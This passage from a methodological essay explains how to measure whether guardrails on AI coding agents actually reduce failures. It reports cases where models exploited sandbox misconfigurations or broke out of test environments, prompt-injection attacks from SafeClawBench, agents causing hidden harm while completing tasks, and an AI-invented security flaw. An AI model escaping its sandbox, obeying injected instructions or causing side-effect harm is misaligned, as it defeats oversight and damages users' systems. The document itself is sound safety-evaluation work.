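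Attempts are still worth recording because they are more common than damage and indicate what would happen if the gate failed. But a team has to say which stage it is counting. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated search of transcripts from its internal evaluations. In evaluations run inside its sandbox tooling, the search found no case of a model breaking the boundary. It did find various misconfigurations that models had used, none of which led to a compromise of outside systems. The number of sandbox failures is therefore zero or several, depending on whether using a misconfiguration counts.

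### When better detection looks like more failures

Suppose 4% of tasks fail without a guardrail, and 40% of those failures show up in the ordinary logs. The guardrail cuts the true failure rate to 3%. It also logs every action it inspects, which raises the share of failures detected to 80%.

| Per 1,000 tasks | Guardrail off | Guardrail on |
|---|---|---|
| True failures | 40 | 30 |
| Share detected | 40% | 80% |
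| Recorded failures | 16 | 24 |
| Missed failures | 24 | 6 |

The guardrail prevents a quarter of all failures, yet the recorded rate rises from 1.6% to 2.4%. Leaving false alarms aside,

recorded rate = true rate × share detected

so the guardrail multiplies the recorded rate by 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. With detection doubled, true failures would have to fall by more than half before the records showed any improvement. This is detection bias, and real guardrails invite it. Anthropic now has a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. That person learns of an attempt that might otherwise have stayed buried in a transcript, while anything the agent would have done next never happens. The classifier thus changes both the failures and the record of them.

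The missed share can be large, and failures can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its security tests on July 23, 2026, and the earliest break-ins it found dated from April. The company first reported three incidents. A wider search found a fourth, which SecurityWeek describes, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives the size of that search in its title. In a later report, published in October, Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but only for the cases "identified to date".

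Counts of software security flaws, like the bug counts on GitHub, depend on how hard people look. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, reports that the organizations that assign identifiers to these flaws had registered more than 100,000 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. According to the security firm VulnCheck, researchers found most of them with the help of AI.

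The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed at about 1.4%, or 1,363 flaws so far in 2026, according to VulnCheck figures that Cornelißen (2026) cites in *100.000 CVEs*. Because the total number of flaws doubled, a steady share means that the number exploited doubled too. If AI had only uncovered flaws that attackers would have ignored, the share would have halved. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers separately counted 141 exploited flaws in eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The researchers attribute the rise mainly to attackers turning high-risk flaws into working attacks more quickly. Detection and danger both seem to have risen, and the total number of flaws can't show how much each contributed. The number of exploited flaws is a better measure because exploitation is closer to damage, although it leaves out attacks that nobody notices.

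Records can also contain failures that never happened. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« Aucun risque pour la sécurité »*, describes a flaw that an AI invented in the database software SQLite. The flaw had the maximum severity score of 10, and two US agencies and the Dutch cybersecurity centre repeated the warning. SQLite's creator had to press for its removal.

The best remedy for detection bias is to leave the guardrail's own log out of the count and examine both arms with the same detector, ideally one that inspects the saved files after each run. If a team cannot do without the log, it can run the gate in the other arm too, set to record actions without blocking them. It can also audit a random sample of tasks with no recorded failure. In the example above, 24 of 984 such tasks contain an unrecorded failure without the guardrail, and 6 of 976 contain one with it. Reviewing 200 from each arm would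 find about five failures without the guardrail and one with it. Those counts are too small for a precise correction, but the team could take them as a hint that the two records are not comparable.

### When the test is wrong

Hidden tests, which the agent cannot read, score the work in both arms by the same standard, but they can still reject good work. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems from real repositories, an agent solves a problem only if its code passes every hidden test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of the 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

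In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One test imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, while its tests cover three. The audited problems were hard for the model, so the rate of faulty problems may not hold for the other 362. But the roughly 82 faulty ones already make up 16% of the whole set.

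Such faults bias a guardrail experiment if they affect one arm more than the other. A type checker might lead an agent to divide its code into different functions, and a test that requires certain names would then penalise the guarded arm. Faults that affect both arms equally make the effect look smaller, because no guardrail can help with a problem whose tests reject correct solutions. Leaked answers can also make the effect look smaller, because an agent that remembers the answer has less need of a guardrail. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from memory.

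False alarms distort the measured effect of a guardrail most when failures are rare. Suppose that, with or without the guardrail, a detector catches 80% of failures but also flags 2% of the runs that didn't fail. If the guardrail lowers the true failure rate from 4% to 3%, the recorded rate falls from 5.1% to 4.3%. The true reduction is 25%, but the measured reduction is only 15%, and more than a third of the failures recorded without the guardrail are false alarms.

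A team can look for these errors before the experiment by scoring work whose quality it already knows, including deliberately broken solutions and several correct ones. The repository's original fix is not enough as the only correct solution, because it passes even a test that is far too narrow. If the guardrail is a test suite, the team has to score the work with different tests.

### Words, actions and side effects

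Many studies use a second language model, instead of tests, to judge from an agent's answer whether it went along with an attack. In *SafeClawBench*, Tian, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared such judgements with harm in a sandbox. They devised 600 attacks, such as instructions hidden in a web page or false entries for the agent's memory, and tried them on five models under four prompt conditions, one of which had no added safety rules. In the text version, a model judged whether the reply accepted the attacker's goal. In the sandbox version, the agents had working tools, and fixed checks tested for harmful changes to files, emails, databases and memory. Each combination of attack, model and condition gave one result in each version, for a total of 12,000 pairs of results.

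| | Harm in the sandbox | No harm in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Reply accepted the attack | 56 | 1,778 |
| Reply did not accept it | 291 | 9,875 |

Of the 347 cases of harm, 291 had passed the text check. Harm occurred in 3.1% of the pairs where the reply had accepted the attack and in 2.9% of the others, so overall the text verdict barely predicted harm in the sandbox. The two versions were separate model calls with different prompts and tools, and the judge never saw the sandbox runs, so it did not overlook 291 harmful acts.

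The choice of measure also changes which safety rules look best. A short reminder placed around the user's message cut the share of replies that accepted the attack from 28.0% to 14.8%, and a longer set of rules cut it to 9.1%. But in the sandbox the two did equally well, with 76 cases of harm each in 3,000 runs, compared with 124 without added rules.

Task completion is also a poor measure of harm. *VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 150 ordinary shell-scripting tasks, each with one hidden test for completion and another for a particular kind of harm. In one task, the user wants a script that appends one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. An agent achieved this by emptying the source file after copying it. Four recent models completed 95.1% of the tasks on average. They completed 58.2% of all tasks while causing the harm and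 37.0% without causing it. A guardrail that prevented all this harm and changed nothing else would leave task completion at 95.1%, so a study that measured only completion would find no effect.

The 58.2% does not measure how often agents cause harm in everyday use, because Chen and colleagues kept only tasks on which an earlier agent had already caused it. Human reviewers also judged 16% of a sample of 25 tasks invalid, for example because the harm test was wrong. The tests check for one kind of harm per task, and only in the final state, so they miss cases where an agent opens a private file to everyone and later restores the permission. To count such lapses, a guardrail study also needs to record the agents' actions, in the same way in both arms.

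### Counting lost work

Dai and Wang's scoring method counts benign loss alongside the failures prevented. Their 15 guardrails are instructions loaded into the model's context, with no enforcement, so the results are not evidence about structural guardrails. The scoring method would work for those too, though. They gave a coding agent 100 tasks, each with one troublesome step, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. The agent attempted each task three times with the instructions and three times without. Abnormal runs fell from 207 of 300 without the instructions to 80 of 300 with them.

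Three reviewers then judged what the instructions had done in each of the 300 guarded runs.

| Verdict | Effect of the instructions | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial | Prevented an abnormal action | 100 |
| Beneficial | Prevented an abnormal action but lost legitimate work | 29 |
| Neutral | No effect | 139 |
| Adverse | Lost legitimate work | 25 |
| Adverse | Caused an abnormal action | 6 |
| Adverse | Caused an abnormal action and lost legitimate work | 1 |

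Legitimate work suffered in 55 runs, more than the 32 classed as adverse, and 29 of those 55 were classed as beneficial. A reader who saw only the totals of 129 beneficial, 139 neutral and 32 adverse runs would therefore miss more than half of the harm to legitimate work.

To judge a single run, reviewers also have to guess how it would have gone without the instructions. Comparing the two arms provides a check on those guesses. The reviewers judged that the instructions prevented abnormal behaviour in 129 runs and caused it in 7, a net reduction of 122 abnormal runs. This is close to the difference between the arms, which was 127. The two methods disagree about legitimate work. The reviewers found losses in 55 runs, but the number of runs that completed all the legitimate work fell by only 21, from 147 to 126, which could be due to chance. One possible reason is that the reviewers had no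 category for legitimate work that the instructions helped to finish, so they could record losses but not gains.

The reviewers could also tell which runs had the instructions, because the text appeared in the logs. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but reviewers who share an expectation can make the same mistakes. Removing the instructions from the logs before review would reduce this risk.

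Dai and Wang also used a combined outcome. A run succeeded only if it contained nothing abnormal, handled the troublesome step correctly and finished all the legitimate work that remained possible. Successes rose from 65 to 105 of 300. This measure counts benefits and costs together, but it gives the same score to a run that skipped a line of documentation as to one that deleted the repository. A team that knows roughly what each kind of failure costs can weigh them instead:

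net benefit = abnormal runs prevented × cost of an abnormal run − runs with lost work × cost of the lost work

With the reviewers' figures of 122 and 55, the instructions are worth having if an abnormal run is more than 0.45 times as harmful as a run with lost work. With the differences between the arms, 127 and 21, the threshold is 0.17. If an abnormal run is 0.3 times as harmful, the two methods lead to opposite conclusions, so the team should choose its method and decide how harmful each outcome is before it sees the results.

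## Checking whether records of agents in use can answer the question

Once a team has defined a failure, the easiest next step is to check its existing records for failures. Agents leave behind logs, commits and pull requests (proposed changes to a repository), some from work done with guardrails and some from work done without them. But nobody assigned the guardrails at random, so confounders may explain a difference in failure rates. An analyst can sometimes remove their influence, but only by making assumptions about what causes what. Drawing these assumptions as a diagram lets other people see and dispute them.

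### Drawing a causal diagram

In a causal diagram, an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second. The arrow of interest runs from guardrail use to failures. At least five other variables plausibly affect both.

| Variable | Why it affects guardrail use | Why it affects failures |
|---|---|---|
| Team discipline | Careful teams add more guardrails | They also test and review more |
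| Task risk | Teams tend to guard dangerous jobs first | Dangerous jobs go wrong more often |
| Model capability | Teams may see less need to guard a stronger model | A stronger model makes fewer mistakes on the same task |
| Date | Products add guardrails and change their defaults | Models and harnesses improve |
| Autonomy granted | An agent that runs unattended seems to need a sandbox | Nobody catches a mistake before it takes effect |

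Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some idea of how strong such links can be. New users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Among agents that customers built themselves, a person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Human approval is a kind of permission gate, and simply comparing calls with and without a person involved would make the gate look more effective than it is, because the calls with a person involved come disproportionately from easier tasks.

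The analyst has to find out whether an agent's autonomy or its sandbox came first, because either can lead to the other. A team that already lets its agent run unattended may add a sandbox for that reason, which makes autonomy a confounder. Another team may install the sandbox first and then stop approving actions because the sandbox makes it feel safe. The extra autonomy is then a consequence of the sandbox, and any failures it leads to are part of the sandbox's effect.

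The repository can also be a confounder. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that the outcomes of agents' pull requests varied more by repository than those of human pull requests did. In 285 of the 392 repositories, only one agent had submitted pull requests, so a comparison that pools the repositories cannot separate the agent's effect from the repository's. A guardrail would raise the same problem if most repositories used it either always or never.

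Such records may also lack a usable outcome. A rejected pull request, for example, is an unreliable sign that the agent failed. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7% of rejections and no visible reason in another 33.1%.

### Adjusting for a confounder

Furia and colleagues, in their causal analysis of programming-contest data, set out the general rule for choosing what to adjust for, which is based on closing backdoor paths. A backdoor path is a chain of arrows that connects the guardrail to failures and starts with an arrow pointing into the guardrail, such as guardrail ← task risk → failures. Such a path can make the guardrail and failures correlate even if the guardrail does nothing. Adjusting for task risk, by comparing only tasks of similar risk or by adding risk to a regression, closes this path.

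The analyst has to close every backdoor path but can do so without measuring every variable. For example, if team discipline affects failures only through code review, a record of how strictly each team reviewed code before adopting the guardrail is enough to close the path through discipline, even though discipline itself is hard to measure.

Suppose a team has records of 2,000 tasks, and task risk is the only confounder.

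| | Sandbox | No sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Risky tasks | 90 of 900 failed (10%) | 15 of 100 failed (15%) |
| Safe tasks | 1 of 100 failed (1%) | 18 of 900 failed (2%) |
| All tasks | 91 of 1,000 failed (9.1%) | 33 of 1,000 failed (3.3%) |

Sandboxed tasks failed less often than the others among both risky tasks and safe ones, but nearly three times as often overall. The overall rates are misleading because 90% of the sandboxed tasks were risky, compared with 10% of the others. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

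To remove the distortion, the team can work out what each failure rate would be if both columns had the same mix of tasks:

adjusted rate = share risky × rate on risky tasks + share safe × rate on safe tasks

Half of the 2,000 tasks were risky, so risky and other tasks get equal weight. The weighted rates are 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5% with the sandbox and 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 2% = 8.5% without it, a reduction of 3 percentage points.

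Changing the weights gives the sandbox's effect on a different group of tasks. Of the tasks the team sandboxed, 90% were risky, so without the sandbox the failure rate for this group would have been 13.7% instead of 9.1%, or 4.6 points higher. Sandboxing the remaining tasks would have lowered their failure rate from 3.3% to 1.9%, or by 1.4 points. A team deciding whether to extend its sandbox to all tasks needs this last figure, which is less than a third of the reduction on the tasks it already sandboxes.

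The calculation works only if each cell of the table contains enough tasks. A team that sandboxed every risky task and no safe ones would have two empty cells, which any statistical method could fill only by guessing. Even in this table, the 1% rate for safe sandboxed tasks depends on a single failure. People also have to label tasks as risky or safe before the outcome, because if they call a task risky after it goes wrong, adjusting for risk amounts to adjusting for failure.

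### Variables to leave alone

Adjusting for some recorded variables creates bias, most clearly when those variables are consequences of the guardrail. For example, a gate on deletions prevents damage by stopping deletions from going through. If an analyst compares only runs with the same number of completed deletions, the gate will seem to do nothing, because the comparison removes the change the gate made. Retries, tool calls, running time and the size of the final patch can also be consequences of a guardrail. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) therefore advises against adjusting for anything that happens after the treatment when estimating its effect.

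The same book warns that adjusting for variables from before the treatment can also bias the estimate, and recommends adjusting only for those that cause the treatment, the outcome or both. Suppose teams with large budgets score higher on a staff morale survey, and teams with messy code score lower. Large budgets also pay for guardrails, and messy code also leads to failures, but morale affects neither. Among teams with the same morale score, those with larger budgets will tend to have messier code, because something must have offset the budget's effect on morale. Adjusting for morale would therefore create a link between guardrails and messy code, and so between guardrails and failures.

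Morale in this example is a collider, a variable that two others both affect. *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (2016) points out that the bias arises whether the analyst puts the collider in a regression or restricts the data to some of its values. The second mistake is easy to make without noticing, because the restriction may have happened before the analyst received the data. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, gives an example of bias from this kind of sampling.

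Agent records often include only sessions that a filter has selected. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* compares auto mode, which blocks some actions automatically, with the older mode, in which users approve actions themselves. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in each of a set of sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share data. Anthropic concluded that auto mode seems to lead to fewer harmful actions.

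That may well be true, but auto mode can look less harmful in flagged sessions even when the two modes are equally harmful. Suppose each mode has 1,000 sessions, 20 of them harmful, and the pipeline flags all the harmful ones. It also flags 20 harmless sessions in manual mode and 80 in auto mode, perhaps because it tends to flag sessions with automatic blocks. Harm then appears in 50% of the flagged manual sessions and 20% of the flagged auto-mode sessions. A random sample of all sessions would avoid this problem, though it would need to be very large to contain many harmful ones. It still wouldn't correct for differences between the people who choose each mode.

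### How one variable changed the ranking of languages

Furia and colleagues studied Google's Code Jam, a contest in which entrants choose their own programming language. They took 1,896 results from 105 experienced contestants who used C++, Java or Python, and asked how the language affected a contestant's rank in each round. The first of their four regressions used only the language. The second added the contestant's identity, the third added the round, and the fourth added the total size of the programs the contestant submitted in that round.

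The fourth model, which added size, predicted rank far better than the others, beating the third by 14.6 standard errors. Anyone who wanted the most accurate predictions would have chosen it, even though adding size nearly reversed the ranking of the languages.

| Variables in the model | Better than average | Worse than average | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, contestant, round | C++ | Python | Java |
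| Language, contestant, round, program size | Python | Java | C++ |

Furia and colleagues used a causal diagram to choose between the two models. Contestants differ in skill and in their favourite languages, which creates a backdoor path from language to rank, and adjusting for the contestant closes it. The contest rules ignore size, so size can't affect rank, but both the language and the contestant's skill affect size. Size is therefore a collider, and adjusting for it opens a path from language through skill to rank. On this reasoning, the third model gives the better estimate of the effect of language, even though its predictions are worse.

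The team also checked the diagram against the data, as far as possible. A diagram implies that certain variables should be unrelated once others are held fixed. One version, in which skill had no effect on size, implied that size and rank should be unrelated among results from the same contestant in the same language. They were strongly related, so the team dropped that version. Two other versions, whose arrows differed from each other, both passed. They led to the same choice of variables, but their passing shows that such checks can rule out some diagrams without identifying the right one.

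The explanation for the reversal is less convincing than the warning. Furia and colleagues suggest that skilled programmers write more concisely, so someone who matches a Python user's program size in a wordier language is probably more skilled. This would make Java look better after adjusting for size, but it looked worse. A likelier reason is that size is the total for all the programs a contestant submitted in a round, so it grows with the number of problems solved. Because Python programs are usually short, a Python user who submitted as much code as a Java user had probably solved more problems, and would rank higher for that reason. In both explanations, size depends partly on the language and partly on either the contestant's skill or the number of problems solved, so adjusting for it distorts the comparison.

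The results are weak evidence about which language is best. The effects were small next to the differences between contestants and between rounds, and the ranking rests on 50% probability intervals, while the wider 95% intervals included zero. The simplest model, which included only language, broadly agreed with the two that Furia and colleagues considered causally sound. In these data, adjusting for the wrong variable distorted the estimates more than adjusting for nothing. An analyst who chooses a model of agent failures by its predictive accuracy runs the same risk, because retries and blocked actions are likely to predict failures very well.

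### Comparing changes over time

Records often show when a guardrail came into use, but comparing failures before and after that date can be misleading. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) shows how large the differences in such comparisons can be. Four projects made a total of 151 commits in the six months before they adopted a coding agent called OpenHands, and 752 in the following months, a fivefold increase. In one project, the immediate increase was 103-fold. The paper says its before-and-after counts should not be treated as effect sizes, because they don't account for a project's age, size or number of contributors. A project may also adopt an agent because work is about to pick up.

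Difference-in-differences is a method that subtracts the change in a comparison group over the same period:

effect = (guarded after − guarded before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Suppose one team adds a sandbox and its failure rate falls from 12% to 7%, while the rate for a team that never adds one falls from 10% to 8%. The estimated effect of the sandbox is (7 − 12) − (8 − 10) = −3 percentage points. The teams don't need to start at the same rate, because any permanent difference between their rates cancels out.

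They do need parallel trends, meaning that without the sandbox, the first team's rate would also have fallen by 2 points. Nobody can observe whether this is true. If the team added the sandbox after an unusually bad month, its rate would probably have fallen by more than 2 points anyway, and the method would wrongly attribute the extra drop to the sandbox. The same error would occur if the team switched to a stronger model at the same time. Analysts usually check whether the groups' rates moved together before the change, which is useful evidence but can't detect something that happened to one group in the month the guardrail was added.

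Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, applied the method to open-source projects that began to use coding agents. They dated adoption to the month of a project's first agent pull request, identified by signs such as branch and account names. They matched adopters to control projects with the same main language and a similar history of activity. There were 606 controls for the 401 adopters that had shown no trace of an AI-assisted code editor, and 73 controls for the 117 that had used one earlier.

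Projects adopted agents in different months, which complicates the calculation. A conventional regression would use some early adopters as controls for later ones, and this distorts the result if the effect of an agent grows with time. Agarwal and colleagues instead fitted a model only to months in which a project had no agent:

log(outcome) for project i in month t = αᵢ + γₜ + adjustments

Here αᵢ is the project's usual level and γₜ is the change that all projects shared in that month. The model predicts what each adopter would have done without an agent, and the effect is the difference between this prediction and what happened.

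| Change after adoption | No earlier AI editor | Earlier AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines of code added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Static-analysis warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Cognitive complexity | +35% | +43% |

Static-analysis warnings come from a program that inspects code without running it, and cognitive complexity measures how hard code is to follow. The rise in complexity is large in both groups, but the trends weren't perfectly parallel before projects adopted an agent. In projects with an earlier AI editor, complexity was already significantly higher than expected two months before they adopted the agent. Agarwal and colleagues found no sustained trend of this kind but called the isolated differences concerning. They also adjusted for the amount of code in each month, which agents increase. This can remove the part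 of the rise in complexity that comes from having more code, so the estimates may capture only part of the total effect of adopting an agent.

*Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) shows that a sound design can still produce a misleading headline result. Larsen and Moghaddam compared 74 Java projects that adopted AI agents with 77 matched controls, following each for 13 months. They counted architectural smells, which are structural flaws such as packages that depend on each other in a circle. After adoption, the number of smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7%, a change that would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.004). The two groups had followed similar trends before adoption, and a test using a false adoption date, set three months before the real one, showed no effect.

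However, the number of smells was essentially unchanged, at +1.1%, while the amount of code grew by 12.8%, so agents had spread about as many flaws over more code. (The three figures don't divide out exactly because the model adds one to each value before taking logarithms.) A guardrail that makes agents write longer programs could lower the number of defects per line in the same way, so an analyst should report the number of defects and the amount of code separately.

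Larsen and Moghaddam started with 90 projects in each group but lost 16 adopters and 13 controls, mostly because the analysis software couldn't handle the largest projects. They recalculated the result under the most and least favourable assumptions about the missing projects and got a range from −9.9% to −2.3%. The confidence interval around −2.3% included zero.

Both teams estimated the effect of adopting agents rather than the effect of guardrails, so their comparisons would be equally consistent with guardrails that help a lot or not at all.

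### Projects with and without AI configuration

Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, came closer to answering the question by dividing the adopters in Agarwal and colleagues' data according to whether their repositories contained AI configuration, such as rules files, tool settings, coding standards or definitions of specialised agents. The main analysis covers projects with no earlier AI editor, 182 with configuration and 214 without.

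| Change after adopting an agent | Without configuration | With configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive complexity | +53% | +27% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +24% | +14% |
| Duplicated lines, as a share of code | +15% | +14% |
| Commits | +38% | +28% |
| Lines of code added | +48% | +69% |

Complexity rose about half as much in the projects with configuration files, even though those projects added more code. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call the finding hypothesis-generating, meaning that it suggests something to test but does not establish a cause. If the files did cause the difference, a few pages of text would do a lot to limit complexity.

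They give several reasons. Teams chose whether to configure their agents, and those that did ran different kinds of projects from those that didn't. Across the full set of adopters, the median project with configuration had 174 stars on GitHub and 389 pull requests, compared with 55 and 87 for those without. Difference-in-differences removes permanent differences between projects, but not differences in how they respond to an agent. A well-run project may review an agent's code more strictly whether or not it has a rules file. Its developers may also use better models, and the data don't show which models they used. The two groups also shared one pool of controls, so the controls for each group may not have resembled it.

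A worse problem is that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues classified every project by what it contained in November 2025, at the end of the study. Of the projects with configuration in the main analysis, only 3.8%, or about seven, had committed any before the month they started using an agent. For most of the others, the decision to add configuration may have depended on how things went with the agent. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues think that teams may have written rules in response to poor code, in which case the true benefit would be larger than the measured gap. But teams whose first months with an agent went smoothly may instead have been more likely to configure it, in which case the files would be associated with success without having caused any of it.

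The groups already differed in static-analysis warnings before adoption. Projects without configuration had more warnings than their controls in the preceding months, so part of the later gap may have begun before adoption. The pre-adoption differences in complexity were small, which makes the complexity result the stronger of the two.

The gap between the two groups is also less certain than it looks from the separate figures. Each rise in complexity is statistically significant, but the paper does not test whether the two rises differ. On the model's logarithmic scale, they are 0.423 and 0.236, with standard errors of 0.118 and 0.077. If the estimates are independent, the difference is 0.187 with a standard error of √(0.118² + 0.077²) = 0.141, which gives a p-value of about 0.18. The 95% interval runs from 37% lower complexity with configuration to 9% higher. This calculation is rough because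 the shared controls make the estimates not quite independent, but a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe three reasons configuration files could be associated with better code. The files could restrain the agent directly, reflect a disciplined team, or help a team learn to work with agents. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. Even if the first were correct, it would be weak evidence about structural guardrails, because most of the configuration consisted of written rules, and the study recorded whether files existed, not whether anything enforced them. The paper nevertheless recommends that teams commit a rules file and coding standards in the first months of using an agent. That advice assumes that the files improve the code, although following it takes very little effort.

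### What an experiment on context files found

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested context files, which are rules files, often named AGENTS.md, that usually also describe the repository. They used 138 tasks from 12 Python repositories whose developers had written a context file. Four combinations of agent and model attempted every task once with the developers' file, once with a model-generated file, and once with no file. They also tried generated files on 300 tasks from well-known repositories.

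The developers' files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4%, with a p-value of 0.21. The generated files lowered it by 2% on the same tasks and by 0.5% on the others. All of these changes could be due to chance. The generated files made runs 20% to 23% more expensive on average, and the developers' files made them up to 19% more expensive. The agents did respond to the instructions. When a file mentioned a package tool called uv, they used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. They also ran more tests and read more files.

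The p-value of 0.21 implies a 95% interval from roughly 1% worse to 6% better with the developers' files, so a useful gain is still possible. A smaller experiment, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), also detected no benefit in three Python repositories, but it could rule out only gains of more than 10 to 15 percentage points. Other evaluations that Dhuri reviews have conflicting results, and at least one found that rules files improved task success.

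The findings of Gloaguen and colleagues and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues seem to conflict because the two studies measured different things. Gloaguen and colleagues measured whether a patch passed its tests, while Denisov-Blanch and colleagues measured how complex the code became. An agent can pass every test with convoluted code, so a file that led to simpler code might not change the success rate. Gloaguen and colleagues also say they did not examine efficiency or security.

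The studies also cover different time spans. In the experiment, each run began with a fresh copy of the repository and ended with one patch. The observational study followed projects for about six months after adoption, long enough for small lapses in style to accumulate and for an agent to build on its own earlier work. All 12 repositories in the experiment already had a context file and the habits of a team that writes one, so removing the file left the tidy code, tests and documentation in place, whereas projects without a file in the observational study may have lacked all of these.

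So context files may slow the growth of complexity without helping agents finish single tasks. It is just as possible that the files have no effect on complexity and that the whole gap exists because disciplined teams write them. Both studies fit either explanation. Telling the two apart would require randomly adding or removing the file in the same projects and measuring complexity over a long series of changes.

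Neither study compared written rules with enforced ones. Dhuri cites such a comparison for ContextCov, a system that converts the rules in a context file into checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% when the same rules appeared only in the prompt. These figures measure compliance, not failures.

### Making the evidence stronger

Records are more persuasive when teams did not choose the guardrail themselves. A company might switch on a sandbox for its teams in several waves, on dates it sets centrally. A team's discipline then has no influence on when it gets the sandbox, and the teams still waiting serve as controls. Using several dates also helps separate the sandbox's effect from that of events that affect every team at once, such as the release of a new model. If failures fall in March for the March teams and in May for the May teams, a model release in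 March can't explain both. But if the company starts with the teams that have just had the most failures, those teams will improve even if the sandbox does nothing. Choosing the order at random solves this problem and makes the rollout an experiment.

A second check uses an outcome that the guardrail cannot affect. A gate on deletions should reduce destructive deletions but cannot help an agent understand what the user wanted. Suppose that after the gate is introduced, destructive deletions fall by 40% and misunderstood requests fall by 30%. Something else must have improved, perhaps the model or the quality of the instructions. If that other improvement reduced both kinds of failure by the same proportion, the gate itself reduced destructive deletions by 1 − 0.60/0.70, or about 14%. The assumption of equal proportions is debatable, but an analyst who ignored misunderstood requests would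 have credited the gate with the full 40%. The pretend adoption date in Larsen and Moghaddam's study works similarly, since an agent cannot affect code before it is adopted.

Sensitivity analysis deals with confounders that nobody recorded. Instead of asking whether one exists, it asks how strong one would have to be to produce the result on its own. For a confounder that a task either has or lacks, and that changes the failure rate by the same amount in both groups:

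false effect = change in the failure rate due to the confounder × difference in how common it is

In the sandbox example, risky tasks failed 10% of the time with the sandbox and 15% without it. Suppose the sandbox does nothing, and careful teams fail on 7.5% of risky tasks while other teams fail on 17.5%. If careful teams ran 75% of the sandboxed tasks and 25% of the rest, that imbalance alone would lower the sandboxed failure rate by 5 percentage points (the 10-point gap between teams × the 0.5 difference in share), which is the whole difference. Someone who knows the teams can judge whether such a large imbalance is plausible. If careful teams ran 55% of the sandboxed tasks and 45% of the rest, the imbalance would account for only 1 of the 5 points.

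The same arithmetic applies to the gap of 0.187 on the logarithmic scale that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found. Strict code review could account for the whole gap if it were 50 percentage points more common in the projects with configuration and if, after an agent arrived, it kept complexity about 31% lower than it would otherwise have been. That is a strong effect and a large imbalance, but several weaker confounders could together produce the same gap. Better models, stricter review and more thorough testing probably tend to occur in the same projects.

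## Designing an experiment on a guardrail

Randomly choosing which runs get a guardrail puts teams with strict and lax code review in both arms, so the experimenter doesn't have to estimate how strict each team is. Many things can still go wrong, and most can't be fixed after the runs finish, so the order of the work matters.

### Stating the comparison

A team can compare a gate on deletions with no gate, with a written rule against deletions, or with a person who approves each deletion. These comparisons answer different questions, so the team has to pick one first. A usable question might be, "On maintenance tasks in our repositories, does a gate that refuses deletions outside the project folder lower the share of tasks that end with a damaged file, compared with the same harness without the gate?" "Does the gate make our agents safer?" is too vague, because the team could choose the tasks,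 outcome and comparison after seeing which choices look best.

The two arms should differ only in the guardrail. Baltes and Treude (2026), in *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering*, used language models to examine 325 published experiments on coding agents. Of the 226 that compared harnesses, 35 had no comparison in which only the harness changed. In 115, at least one comparison changed the model along with the harness, so nobody could tell from that comparison which of the two mattered.

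### Holding everything else fixed

An experiment needs to specify the exact versions of both the model and the harness. A product name can refer to different models from one month to the next, and harnesses are updated often. Baltes and Treude cite a comparison of 35 releases of one harness, Qwen Code, all running the same model. The agent's use of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) rose from about 391,000 per task to nearly 668,000, but it solved no more tasks. The comparison also found between 1.5 and 18 new releases a week across five harnesses. A team that runs one arm this week and the other next week, with automatic updates on, may be comparing two versions of the harness. Only 15 of the 325 experiments reported the exact version of every harness, and only five reported when they took place.

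Other features of the harness have to stay the same too. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) used a harness built so that planning, the available actions and the handling of context could be changed separately. The study kept the access controls and the automatic checks after each edit the same. A guardrail experiment needs the same kind of harness but would vary the access controls and keep planning fixed.

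Both arms should get the same tasks, and these shouldn't be the tasks that inspired the guardrail. A rule written in response to a particular failure will probably prevent that failure, but this is little evidence that it will prevent others. Dai and Wang had failures from 382 tasks, and they used 282 of the tasks to write their instructions and kept the other 100 for the test.

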